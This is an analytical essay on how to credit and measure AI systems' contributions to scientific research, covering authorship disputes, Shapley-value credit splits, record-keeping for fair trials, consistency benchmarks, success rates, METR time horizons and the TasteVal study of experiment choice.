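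The model's share is unusually large because its proof was the first to get the exponent below 2, which settled the question. A better exponent or a shorter argument improves an existing answer. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also contributed by making the proof usable. Tao thinks authors should be able to explain their results in a talk, and by that standard a proof that only the model could follow would have been unfinished. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) simplified the argument again the same month.

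To separate the contributions, a tester would need to compare the model's original proof with the published one. A model supplied the central proof for both this paper and the gluon paper, but their author lists are misleading in opposite ways. The gluon paper's list includes a representative of the AI company, while this paper's has only the two people who revised the proof.

Vassilevska Williams may also have contributed before the model started. The proof works by finding triangles in networks, and she had co-written earlier papers that connect triangles to shortest paths. The simplified proof cites several of them. If the model relied on those papers, she helped it as any scientist helps a student who reads their published work, which doesn't normally earn the scientist authorship of the student's paper.

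### The disputed enzyme system

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced an unpublished finding in biology made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scientists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, as an odd repeating sequence in bacterial DNA. Anthropic had about 950 Claude agents search DNA data for something similarly odd for 21 hours. Constantin reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) that one agent spotted a set of repeats by eye.

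*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the enzyme was already known but the pattern around it was new. The search narrowed about 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring. Lucas Harrington, a biologist, objected that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

If the agents in this search had returned 50 oddities and a biologist had recognised the one worth pursuing, the biologist would have contributed an important part of the finding, much as the AI Scientist's developers did when they chose which of its papers to submit. If the agents had put this pattern at the top of their own list, the credit would be theirs. A tester therefore needs to see the whole list and know who ranked it.

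Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist associated with the University of Copenhagen, said his team already knew about the system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*, reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* adds that Mestre had studied the system for four years and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three. His team had not published its results, and he worried that its conversations with Claude had helped train later versions of the model.

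Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published description of the system. It also said that Claude was not trained on users' input and that the company's molecular biology team had no access to records of that input. The first statement addresses whether the finding was new to the literature, but not where Claude got it. The other two, if correct, rule out the most direct ways Mestre's conversations could have reached the agents.

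In Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), a CNN story, Mestre called the two findings essentially the same. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. A log of the instructions given to the agents could show whether they received such hints.

If the agents found the system independently, the result shows that they can make such a discovery, even though Mestre's work came earlier. But if information from his team reached them, the result shows only that they could recognise something they had been told about. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the finding alone, and Anthropic holds most of the evidence. A useful check would be to repeat the search with a version of Claude trained before Mestre's team first discussed the system with it.

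### Rules for dividing the credit

Even with complete records, people have to decide how much each contribution counts. The simplest rule is to count the work, in hours, sessions or lines of code. By that measure, the agent in *Physics Is All You Need?* did most of the project. But the rule would also credit the agent for the 33 sessions it spent on a design that could never have worked. Volume is an especially bad measure for AI, which can produce more text or code very easily.

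Nguyen's rule of irreplaceability works well for the wasted sessions, because nobody would have needed to replace them. However, Nguyen tried only one kind of agent, and concedes that a different one might have found the right design unprompted. Nguyen would be hard to replace with an agent, but another cosmologist would probably also have known that the blurring depends on direction. The result therefore depends on which substitutes the tester allows. King's proposal to credit whatever caused the discovery has the same problem, because it also requires guessing what would have happened otherwise.

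Nguyen also published a supervision log, a record of 15 problems and who solved them. According to the text, the agent solved ten alone, solved two with a nudge and needed the physicist for three. The detailed table instead lists 11 events as autonomous, including the agent's introduction of the meaningless 0.27. It lists only two events in which the physicist was essential, because it counts rejecting that number and finding the right formula as one event.

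Nguyen is open about the judgement calls, and these differences are small, but they show how much a count depends on where one event ends and the next begins. Nguyen was also a party to the division of credit and noted no case in which the supervisor's advice was wrong or unhelpful. According to the study, this could reflect when the supervisor chose to step in.

Nguyen argues that credit should stay with the human until agents have "explanatory agency". The agent could answer the question about 0.27 correctly but did not raise it on its own. Explanatory agency is a reasonable condition for trusting an AI to work alone, but it is too strict for co-authorship, because a junior student may also need an adviser to ask that question and would still be a co-author.

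Caparelli Piochi avoids percentages and sorts AI involvement into four levels, each with its own form of credit.

| Level | What the AI does | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Carries out computations that people specify | A citation or a mention in the methods section |
| Assistant | Suggests or filters options, and people decide | An acknowledgement with details of the model |
| Collaborator | Generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and people validate them | A structured statement of its contribution |
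| Autonomous discoverer | Does the research independently and originates the core findings | A separate AI contributor section, with named people accountable for the work |

Under this scheme, the AI never becomes an author, even if its discovery deserves a Nobel Prize. Caparelli Piochi compares the AI in that case to a telescope, with the prize going to the people who built it. The most important line is between assistant and collaborator, which is roughly where a human helper would start to have a claim to authorship.

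Levels are easier to agree on than percentages, but they work only if an AI's independence and its intellectual contribution rise together. In Nguyen's project, the agent worked alone for long stretches but contributed few ideas. In the gluon project, the models supplied the central formula and its proof, but people had chosen the question and prepared the cases. The enzyme search is even harder to place because Anthropic and Harrington disagree about what the discovery was, a dispute that levels cannot settle. Anthropic describes Claude as an autonomous discoverer, while Harrington describes its role as closer to that of an assistant filtering candidates.

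### A worked example

The Shapley value is a standard way in economics to divide the value that several parties create together. Each party gets the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. Schwartz's C-parameter project gives rough numbers for two parties.

Schwartz estimated that the paper would have taken him three to five months alone, a rate of about 3 such papers a year. With Claude it took two weeks, a rate of about 26 a year. Every model he tried failed to write the paper from a single prompt, so the rate for AI alone is 0.

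| Order of joining | AI adds | Human adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then human | 0 | 26 |
| Human first, then AI | 23 | 3 |
| Average | 11.5 | 14.5 |

The AI's share is 11.5 of 26, or 44%. Schwartz is unsure of his own speed, but using three or five months instead changes the share only to 42% or 45%.

Changing the measure of value matters far more. If the only measure is whether the paper can be written at all, the AI's share is zero. Schwartz could have written it alone, so the AI adds nothing when it joins second. It also adds nothing when it joins first, because it can't write the paper alone. This answer and the one based on speed are both correct for the same project, because they measure different kinds of value.

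This is only an illustration. It assumes that Schwartz could keep up the same pace all year and that 26 papers would be worth 26 times as much as one. It also treats "the AI" as one party, although GPT and Gemini helped too. Schwartz and the three models could have joined the project in 24 different orders, and a tester would have to know what every possible combination of them could have produced.

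For the gluon paper, the AI's share of finding the formula depends on a different kind of guess, the probability *p* that the physicists would have found it without AI. If the AI would have found nothing without their calculations, its share is (1 − *p*)/2. That is half if the physicists would never have found the formula, and zero if they certainly would have. Strominger told the Harvard Gazette that they might have found a clever trick the next day, or never, so the share could be anywhere from zero to half.

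In either example, an AI that produces nothing alone can't get more than a half share, however good its contribution. If a newer model could write 10 papers a year like Schwartz's without help, and the other numbers stayed the same, its share would rise from 44% to 63%. So a tester has to set both the measure of value and the authorship rule before the trial starts, and then find out what the AI can do without a person.

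### What a fair trial has to record

Separating the AI's contribution from the human's first requires a full transcript of every prompt, every reply and anything else that people or other models supplied. A summary written afterwards is much less reliable. Nguyen's development log recorded the fixes but not who had proposed them, and the agent's transcripts had been deleted by the time of the audit, so the division of credit depends partly on Nguyen's memory. In a second pass through the log, the assessment of how much the human had helped differed from the first for 3 of the 15 events.

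The transcript should include the AI's first complete, unrevised answer. For a proof like the one for 3SUM, publishing that version would let specialists see what the human authors improved. For a search like Anthropic's, the record should also include the candidates that nobody pursued. If the researchers or their colleagues had already discussed the subject with the model, the developer should state what data the model was trained on and who had access to those conversations. An independent auditor could check this without making the conversations public.

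The second requirement is a count of all attempts, including the problems that people tried and abandoned. ChatGPT's failure on the gluon problem the previous spring is useful to know because it shows that the later success came with newer models. That success would mean something different if the physicists had tried the new models on 40 problems and written up the only one that worked.

The third method is to run the same model on the same task without human help. First Proof's autonomous runs do this for proofs. It is best to repeat the run several times, because a single failure may be bad luck.

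If the AI fails alone, the tester can measure how much help it needs. Nguyen suggests comparing three kinds of help for a stuck agent: a general request to rethink its approach, a pointer to the relevant part of the existing code, and an explanation of the missing concept. The tester would give each kind to a fresh copy of the agent at the same point in the work. Testers could do the same with students. An adviser who knows which kind of help a second-year student usually needs could then say whether the AI needed more.

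## What passing the test shows about capability

Suppose a tester has kept full records, fixed the authorship rule in advance and found that the AI's share of a paper would have made a student an author. This is a finding about one piece of work. People who quote it usually want to know what the AI can do in general, and they get there by an argument they seldom write out:

1. The AI did work that would make a student an author.
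2. Students who do such work can usually also learn from it, transfer the skill to a new problem, notice their own errors and choose problems worth solving.
3. Therefore the AI can do these things too.

The tester has established only the first statement. The second is a correlation found in humans, and advisers routinely rely on it. The conclusion also requires assuming that these abilities go together in AI systems as they do in people.

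In people, the ability to contribute to a publishable paper goes together with other scientific abilities because they develop together. A student who derives a new formula has usually spent years getting exercises wrong, finding out why and doing better on the next one, and would find it hard to get that far without picking up the other abilities.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises one explanation from *MIT Technology Review* for models' recent gains in mathematics and coding. Much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This works well when a program can check the answer, but much less well when success is hard to define or takes years to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. This is a reason to expect a model's skill at proving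 things to improve faster than its skill at choosing what to prove.

The mathematician Matt Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, writes that hiring and tenure committees have used the quality of someone's publications as a proxy for their mathematical ability, and that the two are now "rapidly diverging". He was writing about people who use AI, but if a good paper is no longer strong evidence of the ability of the person who submitted it, it is also risky to infer a whole set of abilities in the AI that helped.

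### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that people take it to measure. Here the construct is scientific ability, which nobody can observe directly, so contributing to a paper serves as evidence of it. The strength of that evidence depends on who or what is taking the test. A child who can multiply six-digit numbers in their head is probably good at arithmetic in general, but nobody would infer from a pocket calculator's ability to do the same multiplication that it could solve a word problem.

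The same objection applies to examinations that were meant to be too hard for AI. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, excluded any question that an AI could answer at the time. OpenAI's o1 scored only 8% when the exam came out in early 2025. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that rising scores on it would not show progress towards general intelligence, because benchmarks measure performance on tasks.

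Better evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. While developing the exam, the team at Google compared how people and models did on different kinds of question. People did worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76% correct) and best on visual ones (84%). The order was reversed for models, which scored 98% on the mathematical and algorithmic questions and 83% on the visual ones.

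The two groups answered somewhat different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. Across 19 narrower skills, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, meaning that the skills people found harder tended to be easier for models. The team had picked questions that at least one model failed, which may have exaggerated the pattern. Also, none of these skills is on the list of things a student author can usually do. But the result is a reason not to infer an AI's unknown abilities from those of a person with the same known ability.

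### Right once and right every time

The main purpose of Humanity's First Exam was to measure consistency. Its questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture but need the same skill. Every model answered each question six times. Kelly and colleagues used those answers to estimate the chance that a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

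The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, which scores whole families of questions, they averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 was only 6.6 percentage points behind Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on whole families.

Part of this drop comes from requiring repeated success. A model that is right 97.8% of the time, as GPT-6.2 Astra was, would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time if its errors fell at random (0.978<sup>16</sup>). GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions, which it got wrong nearly every time. It got almost all the others right nearly every time. An adviser can work with an assistant like that after learning which jobs not to give it. Other models were more erratic. On average, about half of the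 shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

The human volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is lower than the best models' scores. They answered each question once, so nobody knows how they would have done on 16 in a row, and the results don't show that people are more reliable. The questions are also unrepresentative of easy questions, since at least one model had gotten each of them wrong. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and these matter more to someone reading microscope images than to someone proving theorems. On the mathematical and algorithmic families, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98% even on the strict measure.

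How the failures were spread within a family matters more for the co-author standard. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had exactly one troublesome question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A model that lacked the skill should have failed most of the variants that need it, so these models had the skill but did not apply it to one version. One good piece of work is therefore a weaker reason to expect the same skill next week from a model than from a student, because the next problem may be the version that the model gets wrong.

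Some of the model's errors on the exam resemble one from the C-parameter project, where Claude used a formula from a more familiar physical system. In 8% of its wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the changed detail. A doctoral student can also make this mistake, but would rarely make it on a riddle.

Testers could give the system several variants of a research problem. They would write three more versions of a lemma, run the system four times on each of the four versions, and referee all 16 proofs. The computing would be cheap at current prices, but few experts would want to read 16 proofs of nearly the same thing.

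### One success and a success rate

A single pass shows little more than that a system's success rate is above zero. A system that succeeds one time in 20 has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt, so at the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt cannot rule out a rate as low as 5%. Ten successes in a row would rule out rates below about 74%, and 59 in a row would rule out rates below 95%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the tester has reported all of them.

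OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows how much the number of attempts matters. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems in mathematics. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that for most of them it received a single prompt. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

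| Count | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|
| 372 problems with a solution or progress | 9%, or one in 11 |
| About 234 problems that OpenAI considered fully solved | 6%, or one in 17 |

The second row uses a figure from Leech and colleagues, who report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By 10 October the company had repaired 14 papers, which is normal for work at this level. At that point 42% came with complete Lean code, and by November about 45% did, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean checks the proof, but a person still has to confirm that the code states the question mathematicians were asking, and nobody had done this for the whole collection in the first few days.

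The model made progress on 372 of the 4,000 problems, so a mathematician who brings it a similar problem should expect no progress about ten times out of 11. Someone who heard only about the successes might wrongly expect it to solve an open problem on request. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, including them makes the cost of each result about 11 times higher.

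A low success rate does not make the model a poor mathematician. AI systems ranked 90 of the solved problems among the 500 most important open problems in the subject, and no student could come close to that. The rate helps predict how the model will do on the next problem from a similar list, but there is no human rate to compare it with. Nobody counts the open problems that a professor tries for a month and drops, and an adviser has usually ruled out the hopeless problems before picking one for a student.

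The success rate also depends heavily on the list of problems. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. Readers can't interpret either figure without knowing how hard the problems were and who chose them. Some of the October successes probably also involved more than the standard effort. OpenAI has said that its most famous result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure, and it published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

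### Where a student-level test still separates systems

A test can't rank the strongest candidates if they all pass it. In mathematics, no student-level test can now rank the leading AI systems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

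The Riemann hypothesis is a more important problem. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians knew that the relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. The October result excluded zeros from the outer eighth of the strip on each side, where earlier proofs had excluded only a narrowing sliver. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the whole hypothesis. If one leading system can do this and another can only prove a good lemma, both get the same result under the co-author standard.

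The test still separates the leading systems from the rest. In First Proof's October batch, the best system got nine of ten problems right, while a harness built on an open-weight model got none. The test also separates the leading systems from one another if passing requires more than a correct proof, such as an explanation that a mathematician could turn into a talk.

AI may be weaker in some areas of mathematics than in others. In combinatorics, Gowers writes, people typically start with a question and reason backwards from it. In other areas, mathematicians start with a circle of ideas and see where it leads. This requires telling interesting observations from dull ones, and in May he did not know how good language models would be at that. Baker similarly says of mathematics as a whole that solving hard problems is a small part of the job compared with finding good definitions, building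 theories and connecting different fields. He also had dozens of problems in his notebooks that public models could not solve in September.

AI systems have more room to improve on this test outside mathematics. When AI agents worked on the central questions of two machine learning studies, the original researchers clearly rejected the resulting papers. A good doctoral student would have been expected to produce something publishable from the same questions, so a student-level test of open-ended experimental work would still have distinguished these agents from better ones. In laboratory science, text-based systems still cannot attempt the physical work.

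### A bar that moves

The graduate student standard used to judge AI is itself changing. After ChatGPT answered several of the easier open questions that supervisors used to give beginners, Gowers concluded that newcomers could no longer contribute by solving such questions. He wrote that the minimum will now be "to prove something that LLMs [large language models] can't prove".

Taken literally, this would make the co-author standard impossible for any AI to pass, however good it becomes. If advisers stop giving authorship for anything a model can do from a prompt, then nothing a model does from a prompt would earn a student authorship. A tester can avoid this problem by comparing the AI with a student from a fixed date, such as a second-year student in 2022, before ChatGPT, and applying the authorship customs of that year. This works as long as there are referees who remember supervising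 such students.

Gowers immediately qualified his remark because beginners can use language models too. They then have to prove something with a model's help that the model could not have proved alone, which may be easier than beating it. But testers now have to choose whether to compare an AI with students who use a model or with students who don't. Students with a model will outperform those without one, so an AI that matches unaided students may fall well short of aided ones. Researchers who recruit students now have to specify whether they can use models and, if not, enforce that.

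Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Publication*, proposed to let the bar move and to record where it was. Referees would judge the quality of a paper as they do now, whoever or whatever had written it. They would then give the contribution a separate grade by comparing it with what the best available automated research system, or pipeline, could have produced on the day of submission:

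- Category A: a current pipeline could have produced it.
- Category B: the work needed human direction at stages that one can identify.
- Category C: current pipelines could not have formulated the question or idea in the first place.

A standard review of several hundred diet studies would be an A, since a pipeline can find the papers, extract the numbers and write up the analysis within hours. The C-parameter paper would probably have been a B, because Schwartz had to step in at identifiable points. Grades don't change as pipelines improve, so a C from 2026 remains a C even if the pipelines of 2028 could do the same work easily.

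Referees need to know what pipelines can do, but most referees' knowledge will be out of date. The proposal would therefore reserve slots in each journal or conference for openly automated papers. The organisers would run the best pipelines on agreed problems and publish the best results, so that referees could compare submissions with them. The scheme doesn't depend on authors being honest about their use of AI, which is sensible because in one analysis the proposal cites, about 0.1% of more than 75,000 papers disclosed any AI use.

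This grading nearly reverses the co-author standard, since it compares a human's paper with the AI of the day instead of comparing the AI with a fixed human. If a journal gave an A to a paper that would once have established a student's reputation, the AI pipelines of that date met the co-author standard for that kind of paper. The share of A grades in each field each year would be a useful measure of AI capability that nobody has at present.

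*Rethinking Publication* tries the scheme on only two example submissions, so it is unclear how often referees would agree on a grade. They would have to judge what a machine could have done, which is at least as hard as judging what a student could have done. "Best available" is also hard to apply when the strongest models are private. In October, a referee who knew only the public systems might have given a C to a result that OpenAI's unreleased model could already produce.

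### Time horizons

Other researchers measure capability without reference to authorship. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's staff first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that estimate.

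The curve can be written as

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

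Every failed task lowers the curve, so a horizon reflects the model's success rate, which a single paper does not show. The curve also shows how much shorter tasks must be for a model to succeed more than half the time. If *b* is 1, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks of 6 hours and 45 minutes, and 99% of tasks of about 16 minutes.

The time-horizon scale is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating through the years of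 graduate school has the same problem, because nobody knows whether the steps from one year to the next are equally large.

Estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain, because few people attempt the longest tasks and some never finish. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is better established than any one model's horizon.

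METR's task suite has also had a ceiling problem. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that the suite had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 soon afterwards was about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update adds longer tasks. The co-author standard is harder to extend, because the only level above co-author is sole author, whereas METR can extend a scale of hours indefinitely.

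In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) objects that the tasks are too tidy. He compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the chart-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The companies' figures come from everyday research work, where instructions are vague and one job depends on another. Work on a real paper shares these features, so contributing to one is evidence of an ability that a suite of separate tasks can miss.

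### Choosing experiments

Many scientists, including Schwartz, think that models are weakest at taste. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) divide research taste into picking a problem, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and measure the last two. They wrote eight new machine learning tasks and kept them secret. In each task, the candidate, who is either a person or an AI model, describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent writes the code, runs it on one graphics processor and reports back, and the candidate then decides what to try next. The agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody tells it whether the candidate is a person.

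Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Candidates had 40 hours of processor time. The standard for each task was the best human attempt, which is harder to match than an average expert's.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It needed roughly 17 hours of processor time to get a result that took the best expert 40. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

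In the transcripts, models were generally worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything, even though the best models found good results with less computing. In the strongest human runs, the experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An adviser would assume that a student who picked experiments this well also knew how to recognise noise, but that assumption would have been wrong for these models.

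Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI label 540 of the models' submissions by originality. None had a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most people and most of the better models combined known methods. Forty hours on one processor may be too little time for anyone to invent a method, or the tasks may not require a new one.

All the tasks give the candidate a score to improve, but most research has no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The experts could see the scores when they worked, so the study can't show whether people would have lost as much efficiency.

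The table sets these measures beside the co-author standard.

| Measure | What it captures that the co-author standard misses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's First Exam | Whether a system is right every time, including on small variations | Anything resembling research |
| METR's time horizon | A success rate that counts failures, on one scale for all systems | Whether the work is new or worth doing |
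| TasteVal | Skill at choosing experiments, separate from coding, with people and AI under the same conditions | Choosing the problem, and writing up the result |

The co-author standard also tests things these measures leave out. Contributing to a real paper means working on a question whose answer nobody knows, while the exam has an answer key and TasteVal has a scoring program. The contribution has to fit with other people's work and satisfy referees who did not design the task. The standard also applies in any field that publishes papers, whereas METR and TasteVal mostly cover software and AI research.

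None of the measures in the table covers choosing a research problem. The co-author standard covers it only if the tester makes it part of the required contribution, which few trials have done because students don't usually have to choose their own problem either. METR came close to testing this in November by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, which involves deciding what is worth measuring. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of the designs useful.
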